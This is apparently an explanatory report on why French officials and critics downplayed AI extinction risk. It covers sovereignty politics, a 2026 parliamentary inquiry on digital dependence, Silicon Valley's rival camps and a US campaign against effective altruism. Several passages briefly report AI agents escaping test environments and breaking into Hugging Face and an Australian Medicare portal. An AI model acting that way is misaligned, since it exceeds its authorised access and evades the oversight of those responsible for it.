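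The government probably did change its mind, but about something narrower than extinction. In 2025 its envoy, Bouverot, saw no evidence that AI could escape human control. By October 2026 its foreign minister, Barrot, said he had seen systems get out of their test environments. Bouverot had based her position on evidence, so new evidence was a good reason for the government to change its own. That would have been harder if ministers had spent those years calling the fear a Californian religion, because a break-in at Hugging Face is not evidence for or against that claim. Neither Bouverot, in her remarks before the summit, nor Barrot, in explaining the Council session, treated the concern as American. When they used that word, they applied it to the companies.

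How deep the change goes will depend on what France is willing to give up. INESIA would need money, staff and early access to models before Barrot's rule of evaluating first could have much effect. A harder decision would come if INESIA's engineers advised against releasing a French model and a minister had to side with them or with Mistral.

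## How sovereignty politics favoured this reading

French governments have wanted a national alternative to American computing for sixty years. When people in Paris began to argue about extinction from AI in 2023, French politicians were already used to describing the danger of powerful American machines as French dependence on them. This history may help explain why many of them saw concern about extinction as another American product.

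### From the Plan Calcul to the cloud

In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker. In the same period Washington blocked the sale of powerful American computers to France's atomic energy commission, which wanted them for nuclear weapons research. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. It backed a new manufacturer, the CII, which never rivalled IBM. In the mid-1970s a later government merged the CII with a company under American control. The plan also created the research institute now called Inria, one of the four bodies behind INESIA.

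American officials had good reason to ban the exports, which was to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but the ban also held back a country that was trying to act independently. People who remember this are likely to look for a similar effect in any American warning about a dangerous technology. The AI commission did so in March 2024, when it saw American domination behind a rule about foreigners' use of computing power.

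The journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber wrote the classic book on the theme, *Le Défi américain* ("The American Challenge"), which came out in 1967 and sold hundreds of thousands of copies. He wrote that within fifteen years the world's third industrial power, after the United States and the Soviet Union, might be American industry in Europe. But he admired American companies and thought they won because they were better organised. He wanted Europeans to learn from their management, spend more on education and form a federation.

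In March 2013 Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly used the title of a report to ask whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. Her question seemed less rhetorical three months later, when Edward Snowden revealed how much American intelligence services collected from American internet companies. Ten years later she accused Cédric O of serving the American tech giants through Mistral, so appeals to sovereignty have not always helped Mistral, the national champion.

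The longest recent dispute is over SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's label for secure cloud services. A 2018 American law lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, so in 2022 the agency added conditions that exclude providers under non-European control. France wanted similar conditions at the top level of a planned European certificate, while Germany wanted to admit more foreign providers. At his Assemblée nationale hearing, O recalled a European counterpart telling him that the Americans protected Eastern Europe with their nuclear weapons, and that the two of them could discuss European sovereignty once France offered the same protection.

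### The inquiry of 2026

Cédric O gave evidence to the inquiry into digital dependence, which ran from 3 February to 15 July 2026. The Green group in the National Assembly set it up. Philippe Latombe, a centrist, chaired it, and Cyrielle Chatelain led the questioning. In her summary of the findings, Chatelain counts 112 witnesses in 45 hearings. She explains that Donald Trump's second term and the spread of generative AI had made old dependencies more urgent.

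Much of what the deputies found has little to do with AI. Nearly every ministry relies on Microsoft. In 2025 the national employment service spent 83 per cent of its cloud budget with three American suppliers, and the family benefits fund spent almost 98 per cent of its own with American hosts. Ministries had more choice than they often claimed. The gendarmerie began moving to open-source software in the early 2000s, and fewer than 2 per cent of its computers have Microsoft Office.

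The deputies examined the report behind closed doors on 8 July, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* counts 18 recommendations and 29 proposals in it, and reports its verdict that France is "vassalisée", or reduced to a vassal. In his foreword to Chatelain's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), Latombe compares himself to Cassandra, who had only one Trojan horse to warn about, and regrets that it took the "MAGA era" to interest his colleagues in the subject. He writes that France had spent years in the naive belief that an ally is a friend.

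Latombe also complains that the press paid too little attention. The official record lists five deputies as present when Arthur Mensch testified on 12 May. If sovereignty shapes how the French elite sees AI, it does so more because people habitually talk about it than because they attend hearings on it.

Latombe asked Mensch about Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for finding security flaws. Vincent Strubel, the head of the French cybersecurity agency, had told the inquiry that he had not used it himself. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Mensch answered that one of his American competitors was very good at "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing). He said that models' ability to find flaws had been improving steadily for six months in every laboratory, and that Mistral's models could find all the flaws credited to Mythos. He added that nobody could consider letting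 Mythos scan the French army's code.

These remarks are consistent if the danger comes from who owns the model. A company that scans an army's code learns where the army is weak, even if its model is less impressive than advertised.

Mensch gave strong warnings of his own. He said that within three or four years Europe would be spending a tenth of its payroll on AI, and that importing all of it would add about a trillion euros to the trade deficit. Later in the hearing he put the annual sum at eight trillion euros, based on 400 million people at 10,000 euros each, but that comes to four trillion. He called the mixture of lost jobs, scarce electricity and trade deficits "revolutionary", and said that France would become a vassal state without a concentrated effort. A sceptical deputy could have called this selling by fear too, since part of the remedy was for governments to buy more European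 AI.

A month later the theme reached the presidential campaign. Contrepoints, a free-market site that mocked the speech, quotes Raphaël Glucksmann, a member of the European Parliament and candidate for 2027, at a rally in Aubervilliers on 13 June. He said that France could not miss out on AI "sous peine de disparaître" (on pain of disappearing), and compared France to the Ottoman Empire, which he said began to decline when it refused the printing press. He promised massive investment in a sovereign AI under public direction. He named "our enemy" as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company behind TikTok.

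Glucksmann used the language of extinction about France, which he said would disappear if it failed to adopt AI. He cast the people who own the machines as the enemies. His list included Zhang, so he was not simply attacking America. Contrepoints replied that he was like someone who watches the Olympics from a sofa and decides that the problem is the athletes who win too many medals.

### How sovereignty could produce the reading

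Neither Mensch nor Glucksmann was talking mainly about extinction, so linking sovereignty politics to the French reading of extinction risk is an interpretation. No known study measures the causal effect. The closest analysis is Pouget's for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2024, which is itself an interpretation of French policy. He thought France's vision for AI was "at least in part designed to oppose" the American and British emphasis on security. He linked it to President Macron's Gaullist wish for a European "third way", separate from both Washington and Beijing.

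There are three plausible routes:

- People discount a warning because a foreign competitor gives it.
- A country that is building a national champion gains if extreme risks seem small.
- Fear of depending on foreign systems takes the place that loss of control might otherwise have had.

### When a competitor gives the warning

A researcher could test whether French deputies discount warnings because of their source. Each deputy would read the same warning about loss of control, attributed at random to Anthropic, a laboratory in Grenoble or a German regulator. If the deputies took it less seriously when it came from Anthropic, the source would explain some of the difference. The researcher would also need a version attributed to Mistral, a French company, to separate the effect of nationality from that of commercial interest. Nobody seems to have tried this, so the evidence consists of remarks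 like Mensch's. When Latombe asked him how powerful a model was, he began with the motives of the company that made it.

A company's claims about its own product warrant some scepticism and an independent check. The inquiry had one. Cyrielle Chatelain cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos attacked weakly defended systems on its own. Mensch also replied that everybody's models can find these flaws, which would make Anthropic less exceptional but the danger greater. Mistral has published models that anyone can download and modify, so if those can find the same flaws, attackers don't need access to Mythos.

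Ordinary distrust of sellers, regardless of nationality, would explain much of this. La Quadrature du Net is suspicious of Mistral as well as of the American companies. French critics also listen to Americans whose interests differ from those of the AI laboratories. The inquiry heard from Meredith Whittaker, the American president of the messaging service Signal, and Chatelain relies on her account of the risks of AI agents. Distrust of foreign competitors also cannot explain why Joseph Sifakis's signature made so little impression in France.

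Jean-Noël Barrot's tone changed in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, whose head is French. Perhaps a French victim was easier to believe than an American executive. But a break-in is also better evidence than a forecast, whoever reports it, so it is unclear whether sovereignty politics explains the change.

### A champion to protect

A government can favour its national AI champion without lying about the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a new French model would raise the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That would mean 8,000 expected deaths among the world's eight billion people, but only 68 in France, while France would collect much of the profit and prestige. A government that counts only its own citizens would find the risk easy to accept. But the same reasoning applies to any country with a promising laboratory, so it can't explain why anyone in France in particular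 would call the fear Californian.

France has a national champion in Mistral. Chatelain writes that the company is now at the centre of the plan to bring AI models into the administration, and complains that the state attached no conditions when it bought a stake. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, also owns part of AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's start-up, so the state has money in the companies of the two best-known French sceptics. Bpifrance plans to put ten billion euros into AI between 2026 and 2030. The state is also a Mistral customer. Mensch told the deputies that about a fifth of Mistral's software revenue came from public bodies, and half of that from French ones.

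To show that these interests shaped officials' beliefs about extinction, a critic would need something like an internal note in which officials judged a warning by its effect on Mistral. Nobody seems to have published one. The joint paper of 2023 shows how hard the government fought for lighter rules, but it doesn't show what the government thought about extinction.

If having a national champion in Mistral drives the scepticism, ministers should have become more dismissive as the company grew. Mistral was worth about six times as much in May 2026 as in early 2024, yet in autumn 2026 Barrot said the risks no longer belonged to science fiction. A defender of the explanation could answer that the controls he wanted would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic first, and so do Mistral little harm for now.

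The scepticism may also have led to the investment. A government that already finds extinction far-fetched has no reason to hesitate on that account before funding a laboratory. LeCun was dismissing the danger years before AMI Labs existed, so Bpifrance's money cannot have caused his scepticism.

The cost of Europe's existing rules seems too small to explain much either. Mensch complained to the deputies about the many overlapping regulations, and argued that such costs always favour large companies, which in practice means American ones. But by his own count, only five of Mistral's thousand employees work on compliance. The release permits that Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio want would be a much heavier burden, because a regulator could delay a product's release. If France moves towards requiring such permits, Mistral will have more reason to call extreme risks exaggerated than it had in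 2023.

### When dependence becomes the gravest danger

Texts in which someone answers concerns about loss of control by discussing foreign companies would support this explanation. Barrot gave such an answer to parliament in June 2023, when he spoke of powerful private interests. The AI commission gave a similar answer at greater length in its 2024 report. Pouget notes that the commission did not want existential risks to drive policy, and stressed the concentration of power over AI, disruption at work and the loss of languages and cultures.

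Shortly before the Paris summit, Latombe and a group of technology entrepreneurs published an appeal in the magazine Marianne. FrenchWeb's *Notre démocratie repose sur des infrastructures technologiques que nous ne possédons pas* summarises the dangers they saw if France did nothing. The state would lose its freedom to decide, companies would lose customers, and Europe would end up writing rules for technology that others had designed. These dangers did not include an AI that nobody could stop.

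The vocabulary makes the substitution easier. Cyrielle Chatelain's chapter on AI has a heading about the risk of losing all *maîtrise*, which means both mastery and control. Most of her summary of the chapter concerns jobs, who will collect the profits, and whether foreign models will shape what French people read. A reader who works on AI safety would expect a chapter with that heading to be about systems that resist their operators.

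This ranking of dangers has practical consequences. Mensch told the deputies that Russia uses AI massively in its drones and that France absolutely had to deploy AI in autonomous systems too, or its conventional deterrent would be too weak. He also said that Mistral's products keep people in charge of important decisions. Even so, someone who feared loss of control above all would be slow to put autonomous systems on a battlefield, a delay that someone more afraid of falling behind Russia would consider dangerous.

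A simpler explanation is that dependence has already hurt people. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. Chatelain records that Guillou automatically lost American digital services and his means of payment. In 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mensch had warned weeks earlier that somebody could cut off access to AI in essential services. An official who put dependence first before the summer of 2026 may have been giving events more weight than forecasts. That is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but it can mislead about how bad each danger would be.

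Pouget observes that many countries, like France, worry most about missing the benefits of AI, and he thinks this gave the French message an audience abroad.

### The same question in other countries

If sovereignty and national champions explained a government's attitude, countries in similar positions should have reached similar conclusions.

| Government | AI developers at home | Position on the most powerful models |
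|---|---|---|
| France, 2023 | Mistral | Against binding duties on models as such |
| Germany, 2023 | Aleph Alpha | The same as France |
| Italy, 2023 | None comparable | The same as France |
| Britain, 2023 | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | Held a summit on extreme risks |
| United States under Biden | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Required reports on powerful models |
| United States under Trump | The same companies | Rejected any brake on AI, but held back some models in 2026 |

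Germany sided with France on the AI Act but opposed it on cloud certificates. In testimony that Chatelain quotes, the economist Cristina Caffarra describes France as the historic pioneer of buying European, a position that lobbyists caricature as protectionism, and Germany as more conservative. So a government could adopt the French position on AI models without sharing the French doctrine of sovereignty. Italy also adopted it, though it had no national AI champion. Worry about competitiveness would explain why all three governments took this position.

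But the table compares positions on a law, and someone can oppose duties on models without accepting a theory about effective altruists. It can show that the French position of 2023 needed no special French cause. Outside government, criticism of extinction concern also comes from other countries. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, has published some of the most careful versions.

Britain is a harder case for the view that national champions make governments complacent. It had a leading laboratory, DeepMind, in London, yet its government did more than any other to put extreme risks on the international agenda. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so British ministers had less to protect, but they still had jobs and prestige at stake.

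The British case fits better with the idea that people discount foreign warnings. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, is a Londoner, and many of the philosophers who developed the argument worked in Oxford, so a British minister could hear the warning from compatriots. British officials are also used to sharing secrets with Washington, so they are less likely to suspect that an American warning is a trap. Yet Britain had also hired advisers from longtermist organisations, and their presence could have led ministers to take the warning seriously regardless of where it came from.

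The United States had the same laboratories under two presidents who took very different views of the danger. Having a national champion may influence a government's judgement, but the beliefs of whoever is in office can still matter a great deal.

### Sovereignty as a reason for concern

A state that can't examine a foreign model has to rely on its owner's account of what it does. Strubel had not used Mythos when the deputies questioned him, and Chatelain used British tests to describe what it could do. If a model misbehaved during its maker's trials, a French minister might learn of it months later, as the Australian government did when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal. Dependence on foreign models would then make loss of control more dangerous, because the people at risk couldn't check the models themselves.

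Cyrielle Chatelain comes closest to making this argument. She writes that the spread of AI raises the question of human control, especially with agents, whose purpose is to replace people in actions with real effects. She reports experts' warnings that a wave of newly discovered software flaws could overwhelm the people who repair them, and she concludes that Europe's capacity to regulate and control the leading systems is almost nil. Her worries about agents are that they need access to private data and that workers or customers can't understand the agents' decisions. She doesn't discuss extinction or a model that resists being switched off, but her reasoning would apply just as well to a more dangerous failure.

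Institut Montaigne's call for a French testing authority and Barrot's remark that governments don't hear of every incident are parts of the same case. Even Mensch told the deputies that a company has to train large models itself to know what is in them and control them, and that safety becomes a real issue once models take irreversible actions.

They differ on what France should do about it. Mensch wants enough electricity and customers for Mistral to reach a gigawatt of computing power by 2029. That would give France engineers with firsthand knowledge of such systems, but it would add another competitor to the race that Bengio wants to slow. An inspectorate would need far less electricity, but it would depend on American companies' willingness to give it access, or on the Commission's power to make them.

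The traditional French answer is openness. Pouget traces Macron's support for open AI to 2018, and the state's support for open-source software as a way to build sovereignty back at least a decade. An open-weight model solves part of the problem, because a French ministry can run it on its own computers and test it as much as it likes, and no American president can cut off access. But nobody can recall the model once its weights are published.

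## Hostility to American technology firms, and the rival camps inside them

French writers who attack "la tech" may be attacking the companies, the owners' politics, the government in Washington or America itself, and only the last is anti-Americanism. Many of them may have no quarrel with America, just as a French official who moves a ministry's files off an American cloud may have none. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, much of this criticism has been about the companies, their owners and the president some of those owners support. The critics mention extinction less often than one might expect.

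### What the critics are against

The sociologist Dominique Boullier wants governments to ban OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In *Bannir les IA voyous*, his December 2025 article for the online journal AOC, he calls them "rogue AIs", after the American term "rogue states". He says OpenAI promised to spend 1.4 trillion dollars while earning about 20 billion in 2025. It took newspapers' articles to train ChatGPT before signing contracts with some of the papers. It also released Sora, a video generator that people can use to fake footage, which Boullier thinks might count as a crime against humanity. He wants researchers and ordinary users to document such failures so that governments can take the companies to court. He leaves the other large AI companies out of the ban, including American ones, so he isn't objecting to nationality. He doesn't excuse these companies, but thinks they have reputations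 to protect and can't risk provoking people too often.

One of Boullier's many complaints is that OpenAI makes alarming statements about general AI to avoid discussing the harm its current products do. He also faults OpenAI for losing safety leaders who left in 2024 and 2025 because it was moving away from safety. One of them, Jan Leike, led a team working on how to control superhuman AI and said when he resigned that safety had taken a back seat to products. So some of those who left held the fear that Boullier accuses the company of exploiting. Executives can exploit a fear that their staff sincerely hold, but Boullier doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

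He is also impatient with commentators who are fascinated by what technology bosses say and read, and who treat it as a new dominant ideology. *Apocalypse Nerds* (2025), by the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, is a book on that subject. It calls the politics of men such as Musk, the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and the blogger Curtis Yarvin technofascism. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview about the book, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) define the word as an authoritarian kind of libertarianism joined to a government that behaves in a fascist way. Hadjadji warns against taking the doctrine too seriously, because it also hides ordinary business. She thinks Thiel mainly wants to advance the companies he has invested in, above all the surveillance firm Palantir.

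The interview contains plenty of apocalyptic talk. Tesquet says that when these men announce the end of civilisation, they often mean their own. But he is referring to the supposed decline of the West, and neither journalist mentions effective altruism or extinction from AI. Jean-Louis Missika, one of the interviewers, objects that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that the other bosses joined Trump out of pragmatism. Tesquet agrees that many did, and says this is why Steve Bannon distrusts them.

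The other interviewer, Henri Verdier, is a former French ambassador for digital affairs. He says the technology isn't the problem and people should focus on who owns it, since AI could have come from public research and open-source models. If a public laboratory outside Paris trained a very capable system by the same methods as OpenAI, his objection would mostly disappear. Someone who fears extinction through loss of control would be just as worried, because on that view the danger comes from the training methods, regardless of who owns the laboratory.

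People who promote *Apocalypse nerds* describe its target differently. A notice for a bookshop evening in Montreuil, OpenAgenda's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"* (2025), groups the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sam Altman with Musk and Thiel as parts of one "anti-egalitarian hydra". The organisers grant that longtermists and accelerationists differ but emphasise the politics they share. On Ausha, the presenters of a podcast with the two journalists name the elites' accelerationism as part of the threat and leave longtermists out of their summary. The Quebec scholar Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, also traces technofascism to a reactionary kind of accelerationism. Readers who take these texts as criticism of concern about extinction may therefore have the wrong people in mind.

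According to Penguin Random House's page for *Cyberpunk*, by the Franco-Tunisian political scientist Asma Mhalla, the book has sold more than 50,000 copies in France and argues that large technology companies form a "parallel sovereignty", which controls people through platforms, clouds and AI systems more than through censorship. Pirić's academic review (2025), also titled *Cyberpunk*, notes the book's focus on the United States and the English-speaking internet. The Citéphilo festival's notice on OpenAgenda, *Cyberpunk. le nouveau système totalitaire*, describes an alliance between an authoritarian-leaning head of state and Silicon Valley's "techno-gourous", and calls the gurus, rather than their machines, "hors de contrôle" (out of control).

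Giuliano da Empoli, an Italian-Swiss essayist who writes in French, similarly pairs autocrats with technology billionaires, as the title of a Lowy Institute review shows, *How autocrats and tech billionaires are disintegrating history*. Such an alliance is a serious worry because it could ruin a democracy even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted, but critics can't use it to show that the systems will obey.

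Other French critics target Washington. After the American administration made Anthropic reserve its most advanced models for Americans, the deputy Xavier Albertini complained in parliament that tools used across Europe had become inaccessible overnight. In his question, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (Assemblée nationale), he presents Anthropic as yielding to pressure from the American government.

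The activist site Contre Attaque attacks both OpenAI and Trump, but it distinguishes between American companies and does not seem hostile to everything American. Its article *Terminator 2.0* (March 2026) denounces a contract that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had asked for clauses against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its chance of a deal. Trump then called it a radical left-wing company. The article also reports that 700 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter of protest, and it criticises France's own ambitions in military AI.

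Hostility to America as such is harder to find. Boullier (2025) comes closest in *Sommet IA*, his article for AOC on the Paris summit, where he writes of a "colonial computational barbarism". He wants Europe to secede from American AI, finding "sovereignty" too diplomatic a word, and he bases this secession on semantics. A large language model calculates which word fragment is likely to come next, and he says it has no reference to the world except what badly paid workers supply when they label its data. Its translations also pass through English, so a French or Estonian user gets a picture of the world built on English categories. He wants Europe, with its many languages, to build systems whose categories experts choose and check in the open.

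But he also condemns Chinese companies, counts the European powers among the colonisers and offers Wikipedia, which was founded in America, as a model. He objects to a way of building AI and to the companies that impose it.

The article doesn't discuss extinction, but its technical claim bears on the risk. If language models are a dead end, as Boullier thought in February 2025, a dangerous successor may be a long way off. However, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on language models. The break-in suggests that such models can do a good deal of damage without the kind of meaning he says they lack, though it doesn't prove that they understand anything.

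The French essayist Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, thinks that complaints about American "colonisation" let France off too easily by making people think the problem comes from elsewhere. He recalls JD Vance lecturing the Paris summit against regulation, but finds the scene too convenient an opening for his book. Both sides, he says, agreed on digitising everything whatever the cost. The day before Vance's speech, President Macron had announced 109 billion euros, most of it private money, for data centres in France. Regnauld also counts 24 uses of "simplification" in a 2024 speech about AI in public services by Gabriel Attal, then prime minister.

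Regnauld criticises people who see a halt or a moratorium, the best-known remedy for extinction risk, as the only answer and don't challenge the capitalist order that funds AI. But he also writes that the technology world isn't a single ideological bloc, which is a problem for anyone who speaks of a "Silicon Valley ideology".

### Who believes what in Silicon Valley

The people French critics group under that phrase disagree about whether AI could end humanity, and those who think it could are divided over what to do.

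| Camp | People | Could AI end humanity? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear extinction and build anyway | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Yes | Careful companies should lead, under some outside control |
| Want a halt | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Maxime Fournes | Yes | Nobody should build it for now |
| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen | He dismisses the fear | Build as fast as possible |
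| Accelerationists who welcome a successor | Larry Page, Richard Sutton | Machines may well replace us | Don't resist |
| Find the fear bad for business | Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella | Huang calls the idea absurd | Talk about the benefits |

The argument isn't confined to California, so the table includes people outside it. Hassabis works in London and Sutton in Canada, and Fournes is the French head of PauseAI.

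Hassabis belongs to the camp of worried builders but does not sound alarmed. Milmo (2023), in *Hope or horror?*, reports that he denies being a pessimist, though he had signed the statement on extinction. People in this camp usually reason that somebody will build the technology, so it should be people who take the danger seriously. Musk took a similar path, signing the pause letter and launching his own AI company in the same year.

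People who want a halt see these builders as the main problem. According to a 2025 article in TIME, developers "grow" AI systems from data without understanding how they work, whereas engineers understand the bridges they design. The article lists Anthropic and OpenAI with Meta and xAI as companies that won't stop on their own. Amodei's sincerity doesn't reassure this camp, because sincere people can still build dangerous systems. A French writer who describes the two camps as one movement with one sales pitch overlooks their open disagreement.

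The phrase "Silicon Valley ideology" accounts least well for accelerationists who welcome a successor to humanity. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Page, a co-founder of Google, calls superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says the technology could displace us from existence and that we shouldn't resist. Page and Sutton are the best evidence for the French critics' charge that Silicon Valley has contempt for human beings. Yet both men object to concern about extinction because it puts human beings first.

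Durano used Thiel's interest in the Antichrist as evidence that Silicon Valley believes in a coming apocalypse. But Thiel uses religious language about AI against people who warn of extinction. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he said that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg as examples. Tesquet thinks the lectures distract from what Thiel does with his money, such as investing in uranium enrichment for the power that AI will need.

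Companies can evidently sell AI without promoting fear of it. Huang and Nadella, who run Nvidia and Microsoft, are trying to present AI more positively in the hope of winning back a public that has begun to turn against it, according to an EFE report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Yann LeCun had scientific reasons for not believing in extinction risk while he was at Meta, but the company also benefited from his position.

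A defender of the phrase can argue that the camps share an outlook despite their quarrels, including a wish to see humans or their descendants become something more than human. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes this case against Yudkowsky and Soares. It uses an academic distinction between "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, and "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman descendants. Someone who minds only final extinction could accept a world without human beings if suitable successors came first. The meaning of the claim that these men want to save humanity therefore depends on what they count as humanity.

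That is a good question, but people now alive would die in a sudden takeover under either definition. The common outlook is also too broad to explain anybody's politics, a weakness Brennan had already found in the TESCREAL label. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that 70 per cent of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left, while Hadjadji and Tesquet's technofascists are on the hard right. Because the theory fits both groups, a French minister can't use it to work out which of them is asking for a meeting.

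### The American government attacks effective altruism

In September 2026 the American government joined the criticism. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* traces its attacks on effective altruism to the escape of OpenAI's agents, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for slower development. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reported that senior figures around Trump had begun the attacks within a week of Coxon's announcement. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

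The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer writes that he first took it for satire. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of trying to force the American military into submission, and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called their ideology "dangerous". Their particular grievance was that Anthropic had refused some military uses of its models. A White House memo, which Axios obtained and ABC Color summarises, attacked effective altruism as catastrophist, "globalist" and cult-like. Trump called the risk from AI a hoax and said that a conspiracy against data centres helped only China.

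Forlini gives two reasons for the campaign. The administration doesn't want AI rules that might let China catch up, and it worries that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. Neither reason concerns the merits of effective altruism. She reports that critics see the attacks as a way to discredit a much wider public anxiety before it leads to legislation.

French readers had heard most of this before.

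| Charge | In France | In the American government |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Arthur Mensch finds talk of artificial general intelligence "very religious" | The White House memo calls effective altruism cult-like |
| Foreign origin | Marine Protais traces the idea to Silicon Valley | The Pentagon contrasts it with "Americanism" |
| Hype or diversion | Mensch speaks of distraction tactics | Trump speaks of a hoax |
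| Regulatory capture | LeCun accuses Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 |

Trump's word "hoax" goes further than Anne Bouverot's remark in 2025 that there was no evidence, because a hoax is a deliberate deception. She left room to change her mind if evidence turned up. Trump used the word after the summer's incidents.

The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured Americans. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that feeling against AI has grown since the campaign began. The escaped agents and the resignation were in the news at the same time, so the campaign may have had little effect either way. But most Americans share the belief that AI could destroy humanity, so it is no longer confined to a small movement, even if that movement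 did a lot to spread it.

### What is left of the word "American"

French critics who call the concern American now have to explain what they mean. The label still describes fairly accurately where many of the concern's supporters live, and a slogan posted by the Pentagon doesn't make a researcher in San Francisco foreign. A French observer could also say that the whole quarrel is American, since the accusers and the accused are both in the United States and the French mostly watch. That is partly true, although the movement has its origins in Oxford.

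The word is much less accurate as a description of whose interests the concern serves. In 2024 France's AI commission suspected that American rules served American domination. Two years later the American government said that fear of AI helped China, and it told the Security Council that it refused any brake on AI. It is hard to describe extinction concern as a tool of American power when the American government rejects it. France had invited Altman and Amodei to address the Council days after the Pentagon's posts.

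The French still have reason to distrust Washington. The administration that called the danger a hoax had also cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models that summer, which is roughly what the commission feared. But Albertini complained about a government acting on a company, which is no reason to think effective altruists were behind the decision.

Criticism of a small group's influence need not mention that the group is American. The Economist made such a criticism in an October 2026 leader that Hindustan Times republished. It found the administration's similar attacks too crude and accepted that effective altruists had a point about the technology's risks, but it worried that many of them in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with the technology. They fear a machine that pursues a single, fatally wrong objective, and The Economist thought a small group of people could do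 the same. It argued that nobody can really weigh the interests of billions of people, present and future, and that someone who claims to may lose sight of the rights and opinions of a neighbour.

The argument applies more strongly to Amodei than to Yudkowsky, because Amodei runs a laboratory and decides what it releases. Yudkowsky, who has no laboratory, wants governments to forbid the work. He is therefore asking for less power in private hands, though everyone would still bear the consequences if his advice were wrong. The argument also applies to people who have nothing to do with effective altruism, such as Musk, who controls xAI but does not share the movement's philosophy. Boullier wants to ban Musk's company for quite different reasons.

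Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, took up the same theme in September. ABC Color quotes him comparing the AI safety movement to Marxism-Leninism because, in both, an enlightened few decide that they must restrain everybody else for their own good. His warning about experts is fair. But he helps run a company that sells governments tools for identifying targets, and that Tesquet accuses of trying to "devour" the functions of the state. A French reader who worries about small groups with too much power would have reason to worry about Palantir too.

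No French critic seems to have remarked publicly that the American government had taken up the French argument. On 27 November, more than two months after the Pentagon's slogan, Le Grand Continent introduced the interview that Puel presented by promising to explain the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution, although it was by then rather well known in Washington. Regnauld had come closest to seeing the overlap several months before the campaign, when he wrote that the clash between Vance and his French hosts hid how much they agreed on. He had in mind their shared enthusiasm for AI. By September, some French critics and the American government were also dismissing people who feared AI in the same way.
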